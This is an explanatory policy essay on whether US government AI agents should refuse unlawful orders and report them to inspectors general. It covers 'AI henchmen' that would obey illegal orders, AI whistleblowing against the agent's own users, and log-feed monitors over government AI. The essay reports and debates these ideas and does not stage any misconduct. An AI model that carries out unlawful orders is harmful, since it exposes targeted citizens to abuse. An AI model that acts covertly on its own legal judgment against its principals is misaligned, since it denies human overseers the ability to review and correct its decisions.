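# Inspectors general as recipients of reports from government AI about unlawful orders

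## What is an inspector general, and why might a government AI report to one?

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a United States government agency who audits and investigates that agency and reports to both the agency head and Congress. More than seventy federal bodies have one. Much of the work concerns money, such as when contractors overbill or benefits go to the wrong people, and some concerns officials who break the law.

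Federal agencies have recently begun to give work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision. An official may order an agent to do something illegal. A few researchers think the agent should then both decline and tell a designated person or office about the order. We can call such a message an AI report. Inspectors general look like natural recipients because they already take complaints about government misconduct. But they also sit inside the executive branch, under a President who has dismissed many of them, which complicates the idea.

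### Officials who refuse

Governments rely on people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused their orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 list from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, credits those refusals with probably preventing a greater catastrophe. It also counts officials who stall plainly unlawful orders, and the friction of a large bureaucracy, as limits on a leader.

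*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller legal account. A government employee who violates someone's rights may face prosecution and sometimes a civil suit, although immunity and indemnity weaken the threat of a suit. An aspiring dictator also needs the cooperation of the army, the police and the civil service, and individuals in them may refuse. Replacing these people with AI agents would remove the fear of prosecution, because software can't be imprisoned. It would also remove the need for their cooperation if the agents cared about the law only so far as breaking it might get their principal (the person they act for) into trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". A henchman would also make a poor witness, because it could not hope for a plea bargain and its memory might be erasable. A government that replaced its officials with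 henchmen would therefore lose some people who would refuse unlawful orders and some who would give evidence about them.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse a President's order to kill a political rival, even if the courts would hold the President immune for giving it. An AI agent has no such duty today, because the law places duties on persons and an AI agent is not one.

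It is hard to say how much protection the human check gives in practice. South Korea is only one case, and many officials in history have carried out unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues call their review of existing safeguards incomplete. When officials delay a lawful policy, they also frustrate the voters who chose the President. People who think the executive branch should answer to its elected head have good reason to want staff, human or AI, who carry out lawful orders promptly. That view doesn't support unlawful orders, but it does raise the question of who decides which orders are unlawful, and an AI agent is not the obvious choice.

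### Frontier AI in government and "all lawful uses"

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, signed agreements that widened agencies' access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, these models now shape what policymakers in every branch read, draft and decide. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, lists uses of AI in rule-making, law enforcement, benefits and grant awards, and says the Department of Transportation is considering whether some AI decisions need human oversight at all.

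The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has adopted AI quickly. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used its main AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, according to department figures reported by the broadcaster DW. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their systems on its classified networks, according to Dawn's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026).

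Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was missing because of a dispute over contract terms. It wanted to keep its limits against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk* describes the sequence of events. The department replied that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would accept only the limits that US law required. On February 23, xAI agreed that the military could use its Grok model in classified systems for "all lawful uses". The department later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

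The department has on its side the respectable principle that a private vendor should not hold a veto over what an elected government may lawfully do. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) responds that the two limits are essential for as long as law and oversight provide no meaningful check on such uses. Both positions depend on the law. The contract phrase (some writers give it as "any lawful use") keeps the vendor from adding limits of its own, but it does not settle who decides, at the moment of use, whether a use is lawful.

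Inside the executive branch, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. The President can issue interpretations of law that bind every agency, and normally delegates this power through the attorney general to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an open question whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse an order that such an interpretation permits. In practice, "all lawful uses" may therefore come to mean all uses that those lawyers approve.

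The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) objects instead that lawfulness is a low standard. An agency can buy commercial data about Americans, combine it with data it already holds, and use a model to infer a person's associates or intentions, all from legally acquired datasets.

The contract phrase also leaves open what should happen when an order falls outside the permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026, which calls for national security AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that operates "in accordance with applicable laws". An agent whose user gives it an unlawful order may be unable to meet both demands, at least if "controllable" means controllable by that user.

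### A running example

Suppose the Defense Department runs an AI agent on a classified network, with permission to search several intelligence databases. The agent normally writes background summaries on foreign military officers. Then an official with authority over it sends it a list of twenty Americans who have publicly criticized the department's leadership, including two journalists, a retired general and the organizers of a protest group. The official wants a file on each person, covering contacts, travel and anything embarrassing. The order cites no investigation or foreign intelligence purpose.

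The agent has grounds for judging the order unlawful. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement activity. Executive-branch rules also let intelligence units collect information about Americans only for listed purposes. But the agent could be wrong. One of the twenty might be the subject of a counterintelligence inquiry that the agent has no permission to see.

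The scenario is invented, but Army intelligence did keep files on civilian activists in the 1960s. The public learned of it in 1970 from a magazine article by Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain.

### Obey, refuse or report

If the agent obeys, the files exist within the hour, and perhaps nobody but the official knows.

O'Keefe and colleagues want a government AI to refuse unlawful orders. Their "law-following AI" is loyal to its principal but only within the law, and they would keep agents without that constraint out of the government posts where abuse does the most harm. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan sketch one way to do this, in which Congress would make law-following a condition of the funding to buy the agents, and the government would have to show through a specified evaluation that an agent meets the standard before deploying it. Their examples include AI tax agents that pick political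 opponents for audit and agents that hack into citizens' devices, both of which are similar to the running example.

Refusal keeps this agent from doing the task, but it may not prevent much else. The official can reword the order, split it into twenty innocent-looking searches, try another company's model, or give the list to a willing human analyst. Colleagues notice when a colonel refuses, and somebody has to find a replacement, but an AI agent's refusal is only a few lines of text on one screen.

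A second difficulty is that refusal makes the agent's legal opinion final for that task. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should form one. It might reason from the legal materials, which risks eccentric conclusions, or it might predict what a court would hold. Many rules that bind the executive branch rarely reach a court, so the agent may have few rulings on which to base a prediction.

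A report helps with both problems. It brings the order to a human who can find out what the official did next, and it makes the agent's conclusion an allegation for someone else to test. The agent can refuse and report together, or it could comply and report afterwards. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI systems working inside AI companies, lists the second option as an open question. Complying first has some appeal when refusing would warn a wrongdoer, who could then destroy evidence. But it looks bad in the running example, because the harm to the twenty people begins once the files exist.

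All this assumes that someone suitable receives the report. The official who gave the order is unsuitable, and *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that even an innocent user might tip off the culprit. The official's superior may have asked for the files. Forethought points out that government contracts frequently require zero data retention, so the vendor often has no record of the exchange and cannot help. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), made on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues that secrecy puts national security AI beyond the reach of plaintiffs and independent auditors, and that illegal acts might therefore go unknown. The recipient has to be outside the chain of command that gave the order but able to read classified material and act on it.

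### Who has proposed automatic reports

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that developers configure AI systems to alert "independent stakeholders" if someone asks for help with a coup, and calls this "AI whistleblowing". Forethought's 2026 policy list broadens the trigger to suspicious AI behavior in government and is more specific about the recipients: "ideally, something like FISA courts or Congressional committees". Congress created the FISA court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and its federal judges rule in secret on government requests for surveillance.

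In the first version, the system that receives the request reports it. The second also allows for a separate monitor that reads the agent's logs and flags what it finds, and Forethought pairs the idea with a requirement to log government AI use comprehensively. Such a monitor might catch a henchman, which would never report its own principal. Neither version has much detail. The 2026 version is one line in a long list and doesn't explain what a court or committee would do with the flags.

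*AIs as Whistleblowers* is more detailed. It offers draft text for a developer's rules and would have the AI weigh how likely and how severe the misconduct is, and whether the AI lacks context that only a human would have. But it covers only AI companies and leaves other workplaces to future research.

None of these works names inspectors general as the recipients. Hardly anyone has argued in print that government AI should report to inspectors general, so the case for it has to start from what the offices already are and do.

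### Inspectors general in outline

The Continental Army had an inspector general in the Revolutionary War, but the present federal system dates from the Inspector General Act of 1978, one of the reforms that followed the Watergate scandal. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) lists the Act's purposes as conducting independent audits and investigations; preventing and detecting waste, fraud and abuse; promoting efficiency; and keeping agency heads and Congress informed of problems. (Lang is New York State's inspector general, so the article is sympathetic to inspectors general.) The Act at first covered a dozen agencies, and Congress added the Defense Department in 1982 and a large group of smaller bodies in 1988. By fiscal year 2024 there were 73 offices with more than 14,000 employees.

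Each inspector general runs an office of inspector general (OIG) with its own auditors, lawyers and investigators. Some of the investigators carry guns, according to *Inspectors General*, a guide from PEER, an association of public employees.

Inspectors general are appointed in two main ways. In the cabinet departments and larger agencies, which the statute calls "establishments", the President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter lists Defense, Justice and Homeland Security among these establishments. The President must choose nominees for their integrity and professional ability, without regard to political affiliation. In smaller bodies, such as the National Science Foundation, the agency head or governing board appoints the inspector general. Roughly half of all inspectors general fall into each group, and a few in the intelligence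 community, such as the CIA's, have statutes of their own. The Defense Department has inspectors general of both kinds. Its department-wide inspector general and the National Security Agency's need Senate confirmation, while the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency appoints that agency's inspector general.

An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency head and must keep both the agency head and Congress informed about serious problems. The agency head and Congress often want different things. Eichenthal and colleagues attribute the long bipartisan support for inspectors general to a sense in Congress that inspectors general report to it as much as to the executive branch. This arrangement gives inspectors general access to the agency's files and someone outside the agency to report to.

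The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress set up in 2008, coordinates the inspector general offices but does not direct their investigations. It sets professional standards, runs training, recommends candidates for vacant posts, and has a committee that reviews allegations against inspectors general. The administration cut off CIGIE's funding at the start of October 2025, and its website went down (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 2025).

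### Why an inspector general and not a court or a committee

A large advantage of Forethought's preferred recipients is that they sit outside the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar argument about testing government models for hidden loyalties. The agencies that could run such tests all belong to the executive branch, which has both the means and the motive to plant the loyalties, so the foundation wants an evaluator outside it. The same argument counts against sending AI reports to inspectors general, who are also part of the executive branch. President Trump dismissed seventeen of them on a single night in January 2025.

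An inspector general has practical advantages over the FISA court and the congressional intelligence committees. The FISA court has judges and a small legal staff but no investigators, and its jurisdiction covers only certain kinds of surveillance. It would have no apparent role in reviewing an order to search records that the department obtained by other means. The congressional intelligence committees have cleared staff and can issue subpoenas, but they are small, and because they are partisan, their interest in a report may depend on which party holds the White House.

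Inspectors general exist in nearly every agency, and those in defense and intelligence employ people with the clearances to read what an AI agent reads. They can compel the production of documents, and they run hotlines whose staff receive complaints and decide what to do with them. They can also investigate senior officials. The March 2026 cases on the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations* page include one on a retired major general who had commanded the US support mission for Ukraine, and another on alleged reprisal against a contractor's employee who had made protected disclosures. Some offices have also started work on AI. The Revolving Door Project notes that the Veterans Affairs inspector general warned about health-care providers who use chatbots without adequate safety review.

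People who believe in presidential control may also find an inspector general the easiest recipient to accept, because the complaint is first reviewed within the executive branch. Forethought has much the same reasons to look for a different recipient.

Another worry is that inspectors general may be in the habit of pursuing cases that produce arrests or recover money. Eichenthal and colleagues observe that arrests, indictments and recovered money have been the main measures of the offices' performance, and CIGIE's headline figure for fiscal year 2024 was $71.1 billion in monetary results. Investigating an order to compile files on twenty critics would uncover no overbilling and save no money. An office would take up the case because its remit also covers "abuse".

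In the running example, the report would most naturally go to the hotline of the Defense Department's inspector general. Staff there could ask who drew up the list and whether it was based on a real inquiry, without going through the official who sent it. If the databases belong to the National Security Agency, that agency's own inspector general could also claim jurisdiction.

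## Does the law let an inspector general accept a report from an AI?

An inspector general can lawfully read a message from an AI agent and open an investigation in response, since the law lets the office act on information from almost any source. But the agent is not legally a complainant. Complainants who work for the government have some confidentiality, protection from reprisal and, in intelligence matters, a route to Congress, and Congress wrote those rights for people. The agent's lack of them matters mainly when the inspector general fails to act on the report.

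In the running example, the agent has received the list of twenty critics and declined to compile the files. It now has to send a message to the Defense Department's hotline, but it may have no way to do so, because permission to search databases does not include permission to send mail. Agency heads must tell their employees how to make a lawful disclosure to an inspector general, according to a summary of employees' rights from the inspector general's office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. They have no matching duty to give an AI agent a channel. Someone in the Defense Department would have to build one and get it approved for classified material.

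### Complaints and complainants

Under section 407(a) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an inspector general "may receive and investigate complaints or information from an employee of the establishment". The complaint can concern a possible violation of law, rules or regulations, abuse of authority, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, or a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety. An order to compile files on critics would be both a violation of law and an abuse of authority. The complainant does not have to prove anything, because the complaint need only concern a possible violation.

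The agent is not an employee, though. Title 5 defines an employee as an officer or an individual who holds an appointment in the civil service, performs a federal function and works under supervision. An AI agent arguably does the last two, but nobody has appointed it, and courts tend to read "individual" to mean a human being. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court read the word that way in the Patent Act and held that an AI system could not be an inventor. An inspector general would therefore have a weak legal basis for treating an AI agent as an employee under section 407.

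Section 407(a) does not limit inspectors general to complaints from employees. Section 406(a)(2) of the U.S. Code separately authorizes investigations of the agency's programs and operations that are, "in the judgment of the Inspector General, necessary or desirable", and these require no complainant. Under section 408(c)(2), the Defense Department's inspector general must also start any investigations he or she considers appropriate in the department, including in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

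Inspectors general can act on complaints without knowing who wrote them. The DoD Office of Inspector General opened its investigation of Major General Antonio Aguto, the former commander of the Ukraine support mission, on June 6, 2024, after receiving three anonymous complaints between May 20 and May 24. An office that doesn't know who wrote a complaint can't know that an employee wrote it, and the statute would have allowed the office to accept all three even if software had written them.

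An AI report could also strengthen a case that people have already started. In September 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General began investigating another senior official after six complaints, and it added nine later complaints to the same investigation.

Alerts from machines have the same legal footing as anonymous tips. Auditors already search payment data for patterns such as duplicate claims, and a match can lead to a case even if nobody has complained. An internal CIGIE list of legislative proposals, which is not an official position of the council, begins with a permanent data-analytics capability for inspectors general. An AI report is more unusual than a payment match because it contains a legal opinion about a particular official's order, but section 406(a)(2) still covers it. The weakness is that the inspector general alone decides whether to act on the report.

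### How a hotline sorts what it receives

Hotline staff typically check whether a complaint falls within the office's jurisdiction and is specific enough to investigate. They may then open a case, close the complaint, or refer it to another watchdog or to the agency's management. A referral to management would be bad in the running example, because it could return the report to the people who ordered the files.

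The statute sets few limits on this sorting. PEER contrasts it with the defined process at the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that handles federal whistleblower cases. PEER warns that an inspector general may ignore a disclosure, pursue only its trivial aspects, or move so slowly that the final report is moot. These are the worst possibilities, but nothing in sections 406 or 407 rules them out.

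On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on administrative investigations that calls for a "credibility assessment" within seven duty days of a complaint. Officials interviewed for Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) knew of no previous timeline. A complaint needs "credible evidence" to go further. The department defines this as "attributable or corroborated information", weighed in light of its source, its nature and all the circumstances (Nieberg, 2025, *Hegseth wants AI used in inspector general investigations*). Hegseth also asked the military departments to explore using AI, with human oversight, to classify and route complaints, so AI might sort a report that an AI wrote.

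Hegseth defends the changes by arguing that weak complaints stall careers and occupy commanders for months. That does real harm to people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. In a letter, House Oversight Democrats (2025), the senior Democrats on two House committees objected that the memo does not specify who assesses a complaint's credibility or rule out treating an unfinished assessment as a rejection. They also objected to a rule that investigators send the subject of a complaint a written update every 14 days, including the next steps. In the running example, those updates would go to the official who wanted the files, who could then destroy evidence or have the agent reconfigured.

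It is less clear what the department did to anonymous complaints in 2025. *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, describes a memo that orders the inspector general to identify complainants. The House letter instead attributes the move against anonymity to a separate memo on equal-opportunity complaints. The rules changed again in October 2026, according to *Hegseth orders Pentagon overhaul of inspector-general complaint rules* (2026) from J News Network, a small Ohio outlet. The department will now consider an anonymous complaint only if it alleges fraud, waste or abuse, or if it backs a claim of serious misconduct, illegal acts or a major threat to public health or safety with specific and credible evidence.

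A good AI report would probably pass these tests. It has no human author, but it can identify the system, the session, the account that sent the order and the order's exact words, so it is easier to attribute than most anonymous letters. The department's logs could corroborate it. Even if the hotline treated it as anonymous, it would allege unlawful conduct and supply specific evidence.

The rules on frequent complainants fit an AI less well. The 2025 memo tells offices to track "repeat complainants", and the House letter says the memo appears to equate their complaints with frivolous ones. One model that serves thousands of officials might send many reports under a single name, each about a different official. A tracking system designed for people could mark it as a repeat complainant within a month, whether or not its reports were accurate.

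### The urgent-concern procedure

Section 416 of title 5 provides a separate route for serious complaints about intelligence. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces the section as of September 2026. An "urgent concern" includes a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. It also includes lying to Congress about such an activity, and reprisal against someone who reported an urgent concern. It does not include differences of opinion about public policy.

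In December 2022, Congress amended the main category, replacing the words "involving classified information" with a test of whether the intelligence activity is a matter of national security. Shortly afterwards, it moved the section to its present place in the Code, where the printed text still has the old words and the change appears only in the notes. There is a good argument that searching intelligence databases to compile files on journalists would meet either version.

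If a human analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency had received the order, she could send a written complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general or to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who covers all the intelligence agencies. If she gave the complaint to her own agency's inspector general, that official would have seven calendar days to pass it to the Defense Department's inspector general. If she could not put it in writing, the inspector general would have to write down what she said.

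The analyst must intend to report the matter to Congress. Once she confirms that intention, the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible", and then sends the decision and the complaint to the agency head. The agency head has seven calendar days to forward both to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments. If the analyst confirmed her intention as soon as the complaint reached the department's inspector general, and every official used all the time allowed, the complaint would reach Congress in four weeks.

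Older guides start the 14 days at a different point. The *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, counts them from receipt of the complaint. Congress changed that in December 2024. Amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal law, show that Congress struck the same wording from the parallel procedure for the intelligence community's inspector general.

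If the agency head has a conflict of interest, for example because the complaint concerns their own orders, they return the complaint to the inspector general. The inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, for bodies within the Defense Department, also to the Secretary of Defense. But the agency head decides whether a conflict exists. And if the Secretary is the agency head with the conflict, sending the complaint back to the Secretary does little to resolve it.

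If the inspector general does not find an analyst's complaint credible, or does not transmit it accurately, the analyst may contact the intelligence committees herself. She must first give the agency head notice through the inspector general and must follow the agency head's directions on security. The inspector general must tell her of each step within three days. She may also tell the committees at any time that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it.

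An AI agent could not use this procedure, because almost every step depends on an employee. The statute covers employees of intelligence agencies, people on assignment to them, and employees of their contractors. A residual clause for other bodies mentions a "contractor to" an agency, which might conceivably let an AI vendor file, but not the model itself. The 14-day clock also starts only when an employee confirms an intention to tell Congress, so an agent could not start it, even if it were programmed to state that intention.

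An inspector general might still decide to treat an AI's report as an urgent concern. In 2019, officials withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine on the ground that it was not an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains that legislation in 2022 then gave inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what qualifies. That authority covers whether the matter is urgent, but probably not whether an AI is an employee, so an agency head could refuse to forward the report because no employee had complained. Section 416(g) bars courts from reviewing the actions of either official, so the dispute would have to be settled politically. The inspector general would do better to adopt the allegation and send Congress a seven-day letter, which needs no complainant.

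### What reprisal against an AI would be

Section 407(c) bars anyone with authority over personnel actions from using that authority, or threatening to use it, to punish an employee for going to an inspector general, unless the employee knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true. Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in 2012, also lets intelligence employees and contractors ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external review of a reprisal claim once they have exhausted their agency's own review, according to ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures*.

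An AI agent has no salary or promotion to lose, so a court award of back pay would not help it. Confidentiality also does little to protect it. Section 407(b) generally forbids an inspector general from revealing an employee's identity without consent, but the official in the running example knows which agent received the list.

Still, whistleblower protection is meant partly to be fair to whistleblowers and partly to keep other employees willing to come forward. The second purpose applies to AI. An official who wanted no more reports could have the model retrained on examples in which it complies, or replace it with a competitor's model. More simply, the official could switch off the reporting function or remove the agent's access to the records that allowed it to recognize the problem. Section 407(c) does not cover any of these changes, because none is a personnel action against an employee.

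Retraining an AI agent because it made a report is worse than ordinary reprisal in one respect. A commander who punishes one human whistleblower frightens the others, but they keep their memories and consciences. Retraining can change every copy of an agent at once, and few people outside the technical staff would notice.

Most changes to an AI system are innocent, however. Departments update their models for many reasons, and an agent that had sent fifty mistaken reports would need correcting, so it would be unreasonable to bar all changes to an agent after its first report. Employment law uses a test for a similar problem, which is whether the employer would have taken the same action without the disclosure. To apply that test to an AI system, an investigator would need a dated record of who requested the change and why, and preferably a copy of the old version, so that someone could give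 both versions the same order and compare the results.

The people around the agent are better protected. Section 407(c) applies in the usual way if the official has an engineer reassigned for repairing the reporting function or an analyst demoted for forwarding the agent's message to the hotline.

### Reports about the law of war

Some unlawful orders concern combat. Suppose an agent helps plan air strikes, and an officer tells it to add a working civilian hospital to the target list. The inspector general's hotline would be open for this too, but the military has a separate process for suspected violations of the law of war, the rules on whom armed forces may attack and how they must treat prisoners and the wounded.

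Defense Department Directive 2311.01 of July 2020 requires military and civilian personnel to report such incidents, normally through the chain of command. It also allows reports through other channels, including military police, military lawyers and inspectors general.

The process does not always work as the directive intends. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that US Africa Command's policy used an outdated definition of a reportable incident, so the command might not learn of every allegation. The DoD Office of Inspector General has recommended procedures for promptly reporting incidents, whatever channel they came through, to the combatant commander (the officer in charge of US forces in a region) and appropriate outside organizations.

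That makes sense when a soldier has committed a crime and the commander needs to stop it, but it is awkward when the commander gave the unlawful order. If an AI reports to an inspector general to avoid the chain of command, its report might soon end up back in that chain as a law-of-war report.

The directive places its duty on people, so the agent would have no obligation to report. But an officer who read the agent's message and found it credible would probably have one. This is one of the few places where existing rules would require a human to act on an AI's message.

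### Three ways to file the report

The department could build the channel in several ways. With direct filing, the agent writes the complaint and sends it to the hotline. With a log feed, a separate system records what officials ask of the agent and forwards suspicious exchanges, somewhat like the monitor in Forethought's proposals. With officer filing, an alert goes to a named person, perhaps a government lawyer, who reads the exchange and decides whether to file a complaint.

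Officer filing has by far the best legal standing. The officer is an employee, so sections 407(b) and 407(c) apply. An officer who works for an intelligence agency and intends to tell Congress can also use the urgent-concern procedure, which lets the officer approach the committees if the inspector general rejects the complaint. Direct filing and log feeds only give the inspector general information. The log feed is less open to dispute than direct filing, since section 406 already entitles inspectors general to see agency records and the feed only delivers them sooner.

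Classified information is easiest to protect with the log feed, because security officials could approve one fixed connection between two systems on the same classified network, and little could go wrong afterwards. Direct filing lets the agent choose what to include and where to send it, and an agent that pasted secret material into the hotline's public web form would cause a serious breach. Since December 2024, section 416(i) has treated a properly made disclosure to an intelligence inspector general as authorized even if the "individual" who makes it lacks clearance. An AI agent is probably not an individual here either, so its authority would have to come from the department's approval of the system. For officer filing, it would be hard to find an officer with the right access, because the agent in the running example searches several intelligence databases and few people have access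 to all of them.

The log is better evidence than the agent's description of it. It preserves the wording of the order, the time and the user account that sent it, although it can't prove who was at the keyboard. The agent's message may explain why the order looked unlawful, but it may also misdescribe the exchange, and an investigator would want the log in any case. An inspector general's administrative inquiry does not have to follow courtroom rules. If the case went to prosecutors, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) would let a qualified person certify a record generated by an electronic system, but nobody could cross-examine the agent about its opinion. The officer could testify only about what happened after the order, such as a search for a real counterintelligence inquiry into one of the twenty people.

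All of this assumes that the log is reliable. If staff who answer to the official can edit it, or choose which exchanges the monitor flags, a log feed may be worse than an agent that can contact the hotline directly. Officer filing is vulnerable to more familiar pressure, because the department would choose the officer, who might delay or suppress the report.

The human and technical routes work better together. The log could go automatically to the inspector general's office, with a copy to a cleared officer outside the official's chain of command. The officer could then file a complaint with full legal standing. If the officer stayed silent, the inspector general would still have a record of the order.

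## What can an inspector general do about an unlawful order?

An inspector general can find out what happened and tell people who have the power to act. The office can read the agency's records, take sworn statements and publish findings, and it can alert Congress within days. It cannot cancel the order, punish the official who gave it or make the agency change anything. These limits matter more with AI because an AI agent can carry out an order in minutes, while an investigation usually takes months.

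### Finding out what happened

The most useful power in the running example is access to records. Section 406(a)(1) of title 5 of the U.S. Code entitles an inspector general to timely access to all the agency's records about the programs the office oversees. That would cover the official's order, the agent's log, records of any other searches for the twenty names, and any paperwork from a genuine counterintelligence inquiry. Only a restriction enacted by Congress that expressly mentions the inspector general can limit this access.

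If someone refuses a request for information, the inspector general reports the refusal to the agency head. Under a 2022 amendment printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, the inspector general must also notify Congress if the information has still not arrived 30 days later. Section 408, as printed in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, puts the Defense Department's inspector general under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" for investigations that need intelligence information, as the one in the running example would.

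An inspector general can subpoena documents and data from a company or a private person, and a federal district court can enforce the subpoena, but section 406(a)(4) requires other procedures for getting documents from federal agencies. An inspector general could therefore subpoena the vendor of the AI model, or a broker that sold the department data about the protesters. A recipient who fights the subpoena can cause a long delay. In *Burlington Northern Railroad Co. v. Office of Inspector General, Railroad Retirement Board* (1993), the inspector general had told a railroad to produce payroll records by August 14, 1990. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the railroad in February 1993.

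Inspectors general have less power to obtain testimony. They can put a willing witness under oath, but the Fifth Circuit noted that their ordinary subpoena power does not let them compel a witness to attend. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) recommended a bill to provide that power, but Congress did not enact it. Since 2009, the Defense Department's inspector general has had a separate power to subpoena witnesses who are not federal employees. The department can order its own employees to answer questions and discipline those who refuse, but this depends on the department wanting them to answer.

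The Fifth Circuit also cited a 1987 case in which a court refused to enforce an inspector general's subpoena because the inquiry concerned national security rather than fraud, inefficiency or waste inside an agency. The running example involves misconduct inside the department, so the case probably doesn't apply, but a vendor's lawyers might well raise it.

An office can use these powers in an investigation or an audit. Laguarda (2021) explains in *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* that investigations usually examine alleged misconduct by particular people, while audits examine how a program works. Here, investigators would try to find out who drew up the list and whether the files exist. Auditors would look at how many officials have sent the agent similar orders and why the department's controls allowed them to. The audit might do more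 good, because every official with an account could exploit the same weakness.

### Telling people who can act

An inspector general's fastest formal warning is the seven-day letter. Under 5 U.S.C. 405(e), an inspector general who becomes aware of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem or abuse must report it immediately to the agency head. The agency head must send the report to the relevant committees of Congress within seven calendar days and may attach comments but, according to Laguarda, must not alter the report. The inspector general does not have to finish an investigation first, so an AI report backed by a log could be enough to justify a letter.

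The letter has to pass through the agency head, who may be the person who wanted the files, and section 405(e) sets no penalty for missing the deadline. But inspectors general can approach Congress directly, because they must keep it informed through reports "and otherwise". In 2019, for instance, the State Department's inspector general requested a briefing with the House Intelligence Committee to hand over documents about Ukraine.

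Each office publishes a summary of its work twice a year. The summary must cover any attempts by the agency to interfere with the office and any substantiated case against a senior employee, which means roughly a colonel or above, or a civilian at or above the top of the ordinary pay scale. When an inspector general recommends a specific correction, section 404(e) of the U.S. Code requires the office to send the document to Congress and to post it online within three days. These rules do not permit the office to publish classified information, so the public version of a report on the twenty files might contain very little. The same chapter does not let the office withhold that information from Congress.

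Inspectors general must also tell the Attorney General promptly when they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken federal criminal law. The Attorney General may decline to prosecute. The running example might not even call for a report to the Attorney General, because the Privacy Act's criminal provisions create only misdemeanors and cover only a few specific acts, such as willfully keeping a system of records without giving the required public notice.

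### "Look, not act"

An inspector general cannot suspend an order, even when certain that it is illegal. Laguarda quotes the political scientist Paul Light, who describes the job as to "look, not act; recommend, not implement". The agency handles discipline, and the Justice Department handles prosecution. Some offices have investigators who can make arrests and carry out search warrants, but they generally need the Attorney General's authorization, and no court can review a decision to withdraw it.

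An agency can also turn down a recommendation. After an audit report, the agency head has six months to decide what to do about each finding and twelve months from the report to finish doing it. If the agency misses the second deadline, the inspector general lists the matter in every twice-yearly report until the agency completes the work. This embarrasses the agency, but the agency head can still choose not to act.

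Congress gave the first State Department inspector general a stronger power, the authority to suspend any project or operation under inspection. According to Laguarda, that official never used the power and Congress never gave it to another inspector general.

Supporters of presidential control have good reason to like this limit. While Congress was considering the 1978 Act, Justice Department lawyers objected that an inspector general who continuously supervised an agency might take over the executive's job of carrying out the law. An inspector general who can only investigate and report leaves that job to people who answer to the President.

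### Could an inspector general approve or block what an AI does?

The Secretary of Defense might try to close the gap by instructing the agent to hold any order it judged unlawful until the inspector general approved or rejected it. Section 422 of the U.S. Code lets an agency head transfer related functions to an inspector general, but not "program operating responsibilities". The statute does not define that phrase, so its meaning comes mostly from the courts.

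*Burlington Northern* is the closest thing to a test. The Railroad Retirement Board pays benefits out of taxes on railroads. It had never used its own power to audit the railroads' tax payments and relied on periodic audits by the Internal Revenue Service. Its inspector general began doing the audits himself and planned to repeat them every five or six years. The Fifth Circuit held that he had no authority to do so, because checking compliance was a job for the Board and the tax authorities. The court said that if he did their work, nobody would be left to oversee it.

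Under the court's narrow ruling, the inspector general could still audit a railroad to test whether the Board's own checks worked, or because he suspected fraud. In 1997 the Fifth Circuit enforced subpoenas against the owners of a sheep and goat ranch because the Agriculture Department's inspector general was examining how an agency ran its wool and mohair subsidies.

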